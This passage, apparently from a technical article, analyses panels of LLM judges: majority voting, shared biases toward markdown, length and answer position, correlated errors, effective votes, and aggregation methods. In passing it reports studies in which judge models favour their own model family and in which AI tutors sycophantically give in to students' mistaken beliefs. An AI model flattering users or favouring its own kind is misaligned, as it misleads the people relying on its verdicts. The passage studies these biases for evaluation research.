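By the same method, and again assuming no ties, the three real judges' markdown scores convert to choosing markdown 88%, 84% and 55% of the time. If their choices were independent, the majority would choose markdown 87% of the time, a score of +0.74. The panel would be nearly as biased as Gemini, its most biased member, and the less biased GPT-4o would have little influence.

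Real judges are not independent, because some markdown versions are probably more attractive than others to all of them. In the extreme case, three judges that each choose markdown 84% of the time do so on exactly the same pairs, so the majority also chooses it 84% of the time. The panel is then no more biased than one judge, but the other two judges add nothing.

A majority vote amplifies the combined effect of quality and bias, whether that effect favors the better answer or the worse one. If three independent judges each pick the better answer 60% of the time, the majority picks it 65% of the time. But if the better answer is in plain prose, and a shared preference for markdown lowers each judge's rate to 40%, the majority picks it only 35% of the time.

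A developer computing a win rate can avoid this by counting each judge's verdict separately instead of reducing each pair to one winner. That is harder with training data, which usually needs a single label per pair, because turning a two-to-one split into one label means taking a majority vote.

### Three-model panels against human ratings

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested panels of current models in October. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Each model used three prompts and four rating scales, which gave 120 judge designs per task. Ten people had rated each sentence in the sentiment task and fifteen had rated each sentence in the toxicity task, from 1 to 7. A design's bias was its average rating minus the human average, after conversion to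 the same scale.

Single designs were off by an average of 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. Averaging three designs that used different models reduced these errors by 37% and 35%, respectively. Most of the improvement came from the second judge, and judges beyond the third added little.

These reductions are close to the 42% expected if the biases were independent and balanced around zero. Some models tended to rate too high and others too low, so combining them cancelled much of the error. The study reports that changing the model reversed the direction of bias in 83% of "design-pairs". This figure would fit the 12 combinations of prompt and scale if models disagreed in direction on 10 of them. In that case, all ten models would have erred in the same direction on the other two, and no panel of them could have cancelled the bias. The figure cannot refer to pairs of models,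 because at most 25 of the 45 possible pairs (56%) can have opposite signs.

Judges that follow the same instructions can also share a bias that comes from those instructions. When the three models had to use the same prompt and scale, the reductions were smaller, at 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. One scale, from −3 to 3, made the judges overrate toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. The average error was the same whether or not the signs of the errors were counted, so nearly every design on that scale erred upwards. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges treat zero as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the scale. Changing the scale would fix this, but adding models would not.

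The reductions may not carry over to pairwise judging, because the bias in this study was a judge's general tendency to rate too high or too low, which doesn't change which of two answers wins. If a judge adds 0.3 to every score, 5 against 4 becomes 5.3 against 4.3. The biases that matter in pairwise judging apply to only one of the answers, such as an extra 0.3 for using markdown or for appearing first. The study did not test whether models differ in the direction of these biases.

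The task was also easier in some ways than judging preferences between chatbot answers, which are often more contested. The judges rated short texts for one quality at a time, and people agreed closely on sentiment, though less on toxicity. The panel results also cover only average bias. The typical error on an individual sentence was several times larger, at 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity.

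The study's other task, in which judges compared answers to difficult exam questions with a reference answer, gives a clearer example of judge-specific bias. On 124 questions, at least 90% but not all of the designs agreed. GPT-5.5's errors on these questions all came from being too strict, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's all came from being too lenient. A panel could balance these tendencies. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency may partly reflect a preference for answers from its own model family.

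### When judges discuss the answers

In all these calculations, the judges vote separately. Some panels let judges read and criticise one another's verdicts first, in the hope of correcting mistakes. Discussion may also spread mistakes, because a bias specific to one judge can become shared when that judge persuades another.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested this with four models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. One model scored two answers and explained why. A second model criticised that verdict and gave its own, and the first then kept or revised its scores. This continued for three rounds. The researchers repeated the process after a change that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the order of the answers, and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same.

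Consistency dropped after the first round of debate and did not recover. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself about MT-Bench answers, its consistency when the answer order was swapped fell from 82% to 72%. The table shows the average drop across all pairings of models, in percentage points.

| Change | Drop in consistency after one round |
|---|---|
| Swapping the answers | 9 |
| Lengthening one answer | 8 |
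| Claiming that most people prefer one answer | 4 |
| Asking the judge to reason first | 11 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. But their measure counts changed verdicts without recording their direction, so it cannot distinguish stronger bias from more noise. If the debate had reversed about one verdict in eleven at random, DeepSeek-V3's consistency would have dropped by the same ten points, even if the model preferred neither slot more than before. The largest drop in the table also suggests general instability, because it came from asking a judge to reason first, which does not favour either answer. Running the debate twice on unchanged pairs would have shown how much of the drop was noise.

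The design also encouraged reversals, because the prompt told the critic to disagree. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of such roles from the effect of discussion in *Beyond Consensus*. Six models scored Korean essays from 1 to 5. The average score was 3.49 from people and 3.35 from a single model judge. When two copies of a model discussed the essays, one told to be strict and the other lenient, the average fell to 2.90. When both copies had the same neutral instruction, it was 3.25. The strict role therefore caused most of the drop, though even neutral discussion was slightly less accurate than a single judge.

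Song and colleagues found that the panel's final score was well below the midpoint of the scores its strict and lenient judges produced separately. Averaging independent verdicts would have given the midpoint. Using different models for the two roles did not solve the problem, and none of these mixed pairs beat the best single judge.

Discussion can also reduce a judge's position bias when the critic does not share it. Ma and colleagues paired GPT-4o-mini with a critic built from a modified open model whose verdict does not depend on the order of the answers. After three rounds, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on swapped MT-Bench pairs was 83%, compared with 79% alone and 65% when the critic was another copy of itself. Llama 3.3 70B showed a small gain on one dataset and a loss on the other.

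A safer arrangement is to collect the verdicts independently and then have another model, a "meta-judge", read them. In the same study, meta-judges were on average one or two points less consistent than a single judge, and no worse when the answers were swapped. Saving the independent verdicts also lets a developer check whether the meta-judge introduced a bias.

### Self-preference and models from outside the panel

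A panel weakens self-preference but can still favor the companies whose models are on it. Suppose three judges from different companies each raise the win rate of their own family's model by 6 points and treat all others fairly. After averaging, each of the three models gains 2 points. These gains cancel when the three are compared with each other, but they leave a fourth company's model 2 points behind.

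*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found preferences of about this size. Judges from four older open-weight families favoured their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 points relative to the other judges. Changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a family-balanced panel.

Some apparent self-preference also survives a panel vote because judges make the same mistakes. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a majority vote across five model families significantly reduced self-preference for four of the five on a coding benchmark, but for none on an instruction-following test. Part of the remaining self-preference came from judges wrongly passing answers on the same criteria. Such correlated errors reduce the benefit of each extra vote.

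### Position bias: swap first, then combine

Judges from different companies can share a position bias, and its direction can change with the task. In Mikhailov and colleagues' multilingual comparisons, twelve judges picked the first slot in both orders on an average of 15.0% of pairs and the second slot on 4.2%. But all three judges that Zhang and colleagues tested on news summaries leaned towards the second slot.

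Combining those three judges without swapping the answers would be a mistake. When two summaries are equally good, the estimated chance of choosing the one in the second slot is 99% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 75% for GPT-4o-mini and 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If they voted independently, the majority would choose the second slot 88% of the time, so the panel would be far more biased than DeepSeek alone.

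A developer might instead look for two judges with opposite position biases. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, two such weak judges were more useful than one strong, unbiased judge for estimating how reliable human raters were. But real judges' biases may not stay opposite. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the second position on the news summaries, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

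Having one judge compare the answers in both orders cancels position bias more dependably than finding two judges with opposite biases, because swapping the answers exactly reverses the judge's bias. This works whether or not other judges share the bias.

A panel is more useful after the swap, because one judge may have a stable verdict on a pair where another does not. On the news summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the swap test on 80% of pairs, GPT-4o-mini on 30% and DeepSeek on 11%. If these failures were independent, all three judges would fail on fewer than 3% of pairs. The true share is probably higher, since some pairs are close calls for every judge. On many of the remaining pairs, the panel's decision would depend mainly on DeepSeek.

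### Tone: a panel of current judges would probably keep the penalty

Swapping the order of the answers cannot remove a tone bias, because the tone moves with the answer. A panel could cancel this bias only if its judges had opposite tastes, and current proprietary judges seem to have similar ones. When Lukassen and colleagues reran CALM, every 2026 judge became much less likely to choose the better answer if that answer expressed emotion.

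Among three of those judges, each from a different company, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still chose the better answer 42% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 38% and GPT-6.1 Sol 18%, for an average of 33%. A majority vote of the three would do worse than Claude alone under either of two assumptions. If their verdicts were independent, the vote would choose the better answer 25% of the time. If the same pairs were difficult for all three, so that Gemini was right wherever Sol was, and Claude wherever Gemini was, it would do so 38% of the time. The second assumption is probably closer to the truth, because the same rewrites tended to change many judges' verdicts.

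Shared bias (b) and a fair response to lost clarity (part of q) would affect all three judges in the same way, so the panel could not show how much of this penalty came from each.

Judges may also share a bias toward flattery and agreement, which led both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini to get some verdicts wrong in JudgeBiasBench. But that test could not have detected a judge with the opposite bias.

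Politeness is the only one of these biases whose direction in each judge is unknown, so a developer would have to measure it before relying on a panel. Soumik's markdown test would work for this, with a plain and a polite version of each answer. If three judges scored +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, their biases would average to zero, and the panel would be worth using to correct for politeness. If they scored +0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, the panel would have a bias of +0.2, and it would be better to use only the third judge.

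## What does agreement between judges prove?

When two judges agree, the verdict does not depend on which of them was used. Their agreement makes the verdict more likely to be right only to the extent that they err on different items. Judges from rival companies make many of the same mistakes. In one test, nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

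### Why two judges might give the same verdict

Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both choose answer A on three different pairs. In the first pair, answer B has a subtle error in a tax calculation, and both judges found it. In the second, B stops halfway through a sentence, so almost any judge would reject it. In the third, the answers are equally good, but A has headings and bold text. The results file records the same two votes for A in all three cases.

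Agreement is weaker evidence in pairwise judging than in some other tasks because there are few possible verdicts. If two models work through a long calculation and both get 4,817, they are probably right, since independent mistakes would rarely lead to the same number. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses this kind of agreement to select answers to reasoning problems. But a judge that must choose between A and B has only one way to be wrong, so two mistaken judges always agree.

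Judges that share more mistakes agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The table shows this for two judges that each pick the better answer 80% of the time. An error correlation of 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means that they are wrong on exactly the same pairs.

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Total agreement | Right when they agree |
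|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 84% | 86% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

A researcher without human labels can see only the total agreement between judges. The two judges with 100% agreement provide the weakest evidence that their judgments are correct, even though their figure looks the most reassuring.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The hope that a larger panel will be more accurate goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters, k, choose between two options. Each voter is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

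P(majority right) = Σ C(k, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵐ, summed over every m greater than k/2,

where C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of k. If p is above one half, this probability rises as the panel grows and approaches 1. With p = 0.7, a majority of three voters is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. If p is below one half, a larger panel does worse. With p = 0.4, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time.

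Two judges are independent if learning that one is wrong about a pair does not change the chance that the other is wrong too. Independent judges can still agree on nearly everything if both are excellent, because both will nearly always be right.

If some pairs are hard for every judge, the judges' mistakes will cluster on those pairs even if the judges have nothing else in common. A shared style bias is worse, because it can push every judge's probability of being correct, p, below one half.

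### How many votes is a panel worth?

The effective number of votes expresses this overlap as the size of an equivalent independent panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is their mean error correlation. To calculate r, a researcher needs the right answer to each item. The researcher gives each judge a 1 for every item it judged wrongly and a 0 for every other item, then correlates the scores for each pair of judges and averages the correlations.

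The formula comes from survey statistics. The average of k independent measurements, each with variance s², has variance s²/k. If each pair of measurements has correlation r, the variance of the average is (s²/k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r). The effective number of votes is the number of independent measurements that would give the same variance.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a mean error correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.52, so the two are worth 2 / 1.52, or about 1.3 votes. GPT-4o was wrong on 35.4% of the items and Gemini on 32.4%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 11% of the items, but with a correlation of 0.52, both were wrong on about 23%. Gemini was therefore wrong on about 65% of the items that GPT-4o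 got wrong.

The table applies the formula to several panels from the same data.

| Panel | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| The same two with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.57 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout | 0.16 | 1.7 |
| All nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The three-company panel that many developers would choose is worth fewer independent votes than a panel of just Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. At a correlation of 0.391, even an infinitely large panel would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. Kohli did not test Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the figure for its pairing with GPT-4o could be different.

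The effective number of votes measures how redundant the judges are, not the size or cause of a bias. Suppose two judges each wrongly choose the longer answer on 30% of pairs, but make these errors independently. Their error correlation is zero, so they count as two full votes, but both overrate long answers by the same amount, and so does their average. Two judges with no preference for length could still have highly correlated errors because both fail at difficult maths.

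Kappa cannot replace the error correlation. Suppose the better answer is equally likely to be A or B. Two judges that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 90.5% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.81, and count as two independent votes. Two judges that are each right 60% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5, have a lower kappa of 0.52 but count as only 1.3 independent votes. The kappas between Shaik and colleagues' three judges therefore cannot show whether any judge was redundant.

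### Nine judges against 100 people

Kohli's main experiment used natural language inference, in which the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The task differs from preference judging, but 100 people had labelled every item, which is unusual, and Kohli used their most common label as the right answer. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each of three datasets, with equal numbers of items with low, medium and high human disagreement.

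On the main dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, which was better than the average judge (67.5%) but about the same as the best judge, Qwen3-32B (71.8%). If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

All nine judges chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If the judges' errors were independent, the expected error rate on unanimous items would be about 0.02%. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was right on 90.9% of these items and only 63.1% of the rest.

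Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous items. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though they didn't always choose the same wrong label. On 22 of these items, no label won half of the human votes. But ambiguity can't explain all the errors, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The judges also tended to err in the same direction. In about half of the 51 cases, they labeled an item a contradiction when people did not, although only 16.5% of all the items were contradictions.

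Using judges from different companies did not solve the problem, as the three most correlated pairs all crossed company lines:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603
- GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.588
- Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3, at 0.564

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from OpenAI, had a correlation of 0.437. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 votes. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the full panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the mean correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

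The only preference task used 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. The panel chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The nine judges were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. All of them favoured the answer in the first slot, even though the prompt warned against it. Kohli randomised which slot held the better answer, so this bias did not inflate accuracy. But if every judge saw a given pair in the same order, the bias would have made some of their errors coincide, and judging each pair in both orders would reduce that part of the correlation.

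These results do not make a single judge safer than a panel, because finding the best judge requires gold labels, and here too the best judge changed with the dataset. Without those labels, a developer might have chosen GPT-4o-mini, which was right 64.4% of the time on the main dataset, 7.6 percentage points below the panel. The exact correlations may differ for open-ended answers, because three of Kohli's four datasets test language inference.

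### Do other models share mistakes too?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found shared mistakes across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

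Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing an old panel with newer and better judges may therefore reduce the total number of mistakes but increase the proportion of them that every judge makes.

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than they would by choosing at random, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. An error in the answer key would also make models that answered correctly appear to share a mistake. But if the key is correct, the panel's majority is wrong whether its members share a flaw or were just drawn to the same tempting option.

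Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, with its answers serving as the answer key for other models. The judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever its own answer contains the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares panels made of repeated votes from one judge with panels of different judges. On LLMBar, repeated votes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were equivalent to barely more than one independent vote. For MiniMax's models the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.3 or 1.4. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

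Mixed panels also performed worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent, and a different individual judge performed best on each of three preference datasets. Yang and colleagues point out that if a chatbot's score changes after switching judges, the new judge may be more accurate or may just have different biases.

More recent work has found the same problem in longer, more realistic tasks. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences. A single model agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of humans. Their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.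 Mueller tried six remedies, including a more diverse set of models, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the scores.

### When every judge accepts a false claim

Shared errors are most dangerous when a developer skips further checks because the judges agree unanimously. Zhou and Lin (2026) measured this risk in *JuryProbe* using short factual claims. They changed a number or a name in true claims to make them false, then asked three small open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google whether each claim was true. They counted a false consensus when all three models accepted a false claim.

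The results include only false claims that GPT-4o could recognise as false, to exclude those that might be too obscure for any model. With altered numbers, all three judges accepted 15.9% of the false claims, 3.13 times the rate that independent errors would produce. With altered names, all three accepted 3.1%, 18.13 times the corresponding independent rate.

The rarer failure has the larger ratio of observed to expected false consensus. For altered names, independent errors would have produced a false consensus on less than 0.2% of claims, so even a few cases make the ratio large. In a further set with other altered details, the ratio was 54.55, but the 0.3% rate of false consensus was a single claim out of 296. A developer can use the percentage to judge how often the panel will fail, and the ratio to judge how misleading it would be to assume that the judges' errors are independent.

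A common safeguard is to check only the claims on which the judges disagree. On the altered numbers, this reduced the share of false claims accepted from 42.7% to 20.1%. The judges had all agreed to accept the remaining false claims, so a check triggered by disagreement could not catch them.

Giving the same judges a trusted source text for each claim eliminated false consensus in both sets. Of 190 false scientific claims, the number they unanimously accepted fell from 10 to none. Without sources, a panel of larger models unanimously accepted 21.

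The method depends on good sources. When Zhou and Lin replaced the trusted texts for the scientific claims with passages from a simple search program, the panel accepted few false claims, but it also accepted only about a third of the true ones or fewer, down from 59.5% without sources. In preference judging, a source text can settle whether an answer's facts are right, but not whether its tone or length is appropriate.

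### Judges agree with each other more than with people

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the typed decision model Jev rated essays, dialogues and answers against written criteria. The figures below are quadratic-weighted kappas, which give partial credit when two ratings are close. The last column shows how well individual human raters agreed with the other raters.

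| Material | Judges with each other | Judges with human labels | Human raters with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single dialogue turns (FED) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues (FED) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
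| Dialogue replies (PersonaChat) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels on all seven sets. A shared bias could cause this, but so could noisy labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong, two perfect judges will agree with each other on every item but with the labels on only 80%. The human raters also often disagreed with one another. On four of the six sets where the comparison was available, the judges agreed with the labels more than individual raters agreed with one another.

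The direction of the errors is stronger evidence of a shared bias. On six of the seven sets, all four judges gave lower ratings on average than people did. On the essays, 36.3% of human ratings were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of any judge's ratings. Random noise in the labels would not make all the judges this much harsher. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, in which case better instructions might help more than adding another judge.

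The judges also repeated one another's mistakes. On 84 ratings where Jev was confident but wrong, the three language models gave the same wrong rating 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so 94.8% of the time. However, of the 72 ratings that had several human raters, the raters had disagreed on 62.

Other studies have found a similar gap. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in maths tutoring conversations. The models' kappas were 0.755 to 0.781 with each other but 0.524 to 0.597 with labels people agreed on after discussion. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) checks four judges against the stricter of two independent clinicians on 50 medical answers and reports the direction of each error.

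| Judge | Too lenient | Too strict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus | 16 | 3 |
| Gemini | 12 | 3 |
| Grok | 10 | 4 |

All four judges were too lenient much more often than too strict. But the two clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (kappa = 0.47), so a different clinician might have found less leniency.

A judge's measured agreement with humans can vary greatly depending on who provides the human ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers.

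### The same ranking with the same bias

Judges often disagree about individual answers but rank the models in the same order. This agreement may not be independent confirmation, because a shared bias can also produce it. Suppose three models, K, L and M, write answers averaging 100, 200 and 300 words. Three judges differ in strictness, but all add points for length. These invented scores show the result.

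| Chatbot | Score without length bias | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K (100 words) | 7.4 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| L (200 words) | 7.2 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| M (300 words) | 7.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 8.5 |

Suppose every judge prefers longer answers, and the worse a chatbot is, the longer its answers are. If that preference is strong enough, every judge will rank three such chatbots in reverse order of quality, yet the rank correlation between any two judges will be 1. If the three chatbots wrote answers of the same length, the judges would agree on the right order, and their bias would go unnoticed until someone added a chatbot that wrote longer answers. A shared preference for length is a realistic assumption, since all four judges in Zarei and colleagues' experiment favoured the longer of two uncontrolled summaries.

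Agreement on a ranking also depends on the task. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that four of five judges ranked the models identically on the MindEval benchmark, while on MT-Bench the same number of judges put three different models first. On both benchmarks, some judges gave significantly higher scores than others, so the identical rankings on MindEval did not mean the judges used the same standard.

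In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), five judges compared answers from nine chatbots in 4,000 Chatbot Arena conversations that people had also voted on. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came closest to the human ranking, each ordering 34 of the 36 pairs of chatbots as people did. Yet the two judges differed from the human votes in much the same way. The table shows how many percentage points each judge's average score for a company's chatbots was above or below the voters' average.

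| Chatbots from | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Google | +12.6 | +15.5 |
| OpenAI | +9.9 | +12.5 |
| Alibaba | −3.2 | −6.2 |
| Mistral | −6.6 | −10.5 |
| Anthropic | −10.4 | −11.0 |

Voters also put Google's and OpenAI's chatbots at the top and Anthropic's at the bottom, so these differences widened the gaps between companies without much changing the order. The differences may not all be bias, because a single visitor's vote is noisy. Noise pulls human win rates towards 50%, so a more consistent judge with the same preferences would produce wider gaps. All five judges scored Alibaba's and Mistral's chatbots lower than people did, by as much as 19 points. Noise is a less convincing explanation for those low scores, because voters had placed both companies' chatbots in the middle.

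### What disagreement is good for

Disagreement between judges can expose an unreliable one even without human labels. Han and Kim tested judges on 23 pairs of chatbots for which human voters had a clear winner. GPT-6 Luna, with its reasoning turned off, reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only seven. Requiring Haiku to agree removed six of the seven errors but left conclusions for only eight of the 23 pairs.

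Haiku and Flash-Lite, in contrast, agreed on all 23 pairs and were right on 22, so their agreement was no more accurate than either judge alone. Agreement with a second judge therefore helped only when one of the judges was poor. Han and Kim note that a developer who sees two judges agree cannot tell which case applies.

Disagreement between judges also shows where human review is most useful. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), two judges checked whether AI tutors had given in to students' mistaken beliefs. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and found sycophancy in 520 of them. The judge that flagged sycophancy was nearly always right, so a majority vote or a coin toss would have settled these cases poorly.

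The researchers also reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases on which the judges agreed. In ten of them, both judges had passed an answer that the researchers considered sycophantic. With a sample of 100, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. Even if the review had found no errors, a rate of up to about 3% would still have been plausible. A developer who sends only disagreements to human reviewers would miss these cases, so the reviewers also need to check a random sample of the verdicts on which every judge agrees.

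## Can weighted votes or human labels remove a shared bias?

Weighted votes can limit the influence of an unreliable judge, but on their own they cannot distinguish a preference that all the judges share from quality. Human labels can make that distinction, unless the labelers share the preference.

### Why votes alone cannot separate taste from quality

When markdown answers win more votes, the cause may be the judge's taste for markdown, the answers' quality or both. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) showed that collecting more votes does not separate the two. Let θ be an answer's quality, x its formatting (1 for markdown, 0 for plain) and c the judge's taste for markdown. The votes depend only on θ + cx, so raising θ by δx and lowering c by δ changes nothing. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the votes contained no information about c, even in the largest sets,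 which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. A program that fits this model will still print a value for c, but that value comes from a built-in assumption that quality and formatting are unrelated.

Adding judges solves only part of the problem. Comparing their votes can reveal that one judge likes markdown more than another does, but it can't reveal how much of that liking they all share. If we lower every judge's c by the same δ and raise θ by δx, all the votes again stay the same.

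Changing what the judges compare solves the problem. Xu and colleagues showed judges a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, so quality cancelled out and the votes determined c.

### Methods that trust the majority

The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, estimates each judge's error rates without an answer key. It usually starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as correct and counting how often each judge departs from it. It then votes again, giving more weight to reliable judges, recounts the errors, and repeats these steps until the verdicts stop changing. If a judge is right with probability p whichever answer is better, its vote has a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). A judge that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2 and can outvote five judges that are right 60% of the time, whose weights are 0.4 each.

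Weighting judges by how often they agree with the majority assumes that they make their mistakes independently. Suppose judges A and B always choose the markdown answer, and judge C always chooses the better one, which is in markdown half the time. Markdown wins every majority vote, so A and B appear to be right 100% of the time and C only 50%. C's weight is the log of its apparent odds of being right, ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the weighted vote ignores the only good judge.

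*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared Dawid–Skene with a simple majority vote on six datasets, using 11 to 20 small open models as judges. Dawid–Skene did better on three datasets and worse on the other three. On a set of summaries, its accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 60.0% for the majority vote, but on PKU-BETTER, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, its accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 70.1%.

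*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) protects a panel against judges that fail outright by replacing the average of the judges' scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the scores. For a single score, this is the ordinary median. If three judges give 4, 4.5 and 0, and the 0 comes from a garbled reply, the mean is 2.8 and the median is 4.

Taking the median of the judges' scores assumes that judges are unbiased when they work properly and that only a minority fail. If an answer deserves 3 and two of the three judges add a point for its formatting, the scores are 4, 4 and 3. The mean is about 3.7 and the median is 4, so using the median instead of the mean makes the shared bias worse. With only two judges, the method has no effect, because every value between their scores has the same total distance from the two scores.

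In one test, Acharya and colleagues replaced 30% of the judges' score sheets with random extreme scores. A three-judge panel's typical error was 1.18 with the geometric median, about 19% lower than the 1.45 with the mean. Without injected failures, the geometric median was slightly less accurate, by up to 6.4%. Real failures were usually much rarer than 30%. On average, judges returned unreadable replies 0.6% of the time on one dataset and 3.4% on another, although the smallest judge's rate reached 33%.

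UDA trains a correction that brings judges closer to their consensus. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, had ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge one another's answers. Each judge's verdicts produced a set of Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

With K = 32, a win in an even match adds 16 points. UDA uses a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and soften the verdict. The network compares the two answers with each other and with the answer the judge would have written, which helps it discount self-preference. Training moves each judge's ratings towards the average of all ten judges.

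On 100 new prompts with human labels, UDA reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. But the unweighted average of the ten judges' original ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so a developer who already has all ten sets of ratings would do better to average them. UDA is more useful for correcting one judge when the others are not available.

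A biased consensus can make a good judge worse. Suppose three judges overrate a chatbot by 3, 3 and 0 points. Their average bias is 2, so moving each judge halfway towards the consensus gives biases of 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The total is still 6, but the third judge is now biased too. If the biases had been +3, −3 and 0, the same step would have halved their total size. Zhang and colleagues warn that UDA may reinforce a bias shared by most of the judges.

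Their experiment also shows that closer agreement does not guarantee better verdicts. When they removed the information about the judge's own answers, the judges agreed even more closely, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, below the original 0.651.

### Looking for the hidden factors

CARE allows for shared biases directly. It assumes that the judges' scores depend on quality, on a few hidden factors such as length, and on links between particular judges. The version for numerical scores has four steps:

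1. Calculate how each judge's scores vary with those of every other judge.
2. Separate links between particular judges from factors that affect many judges at once.
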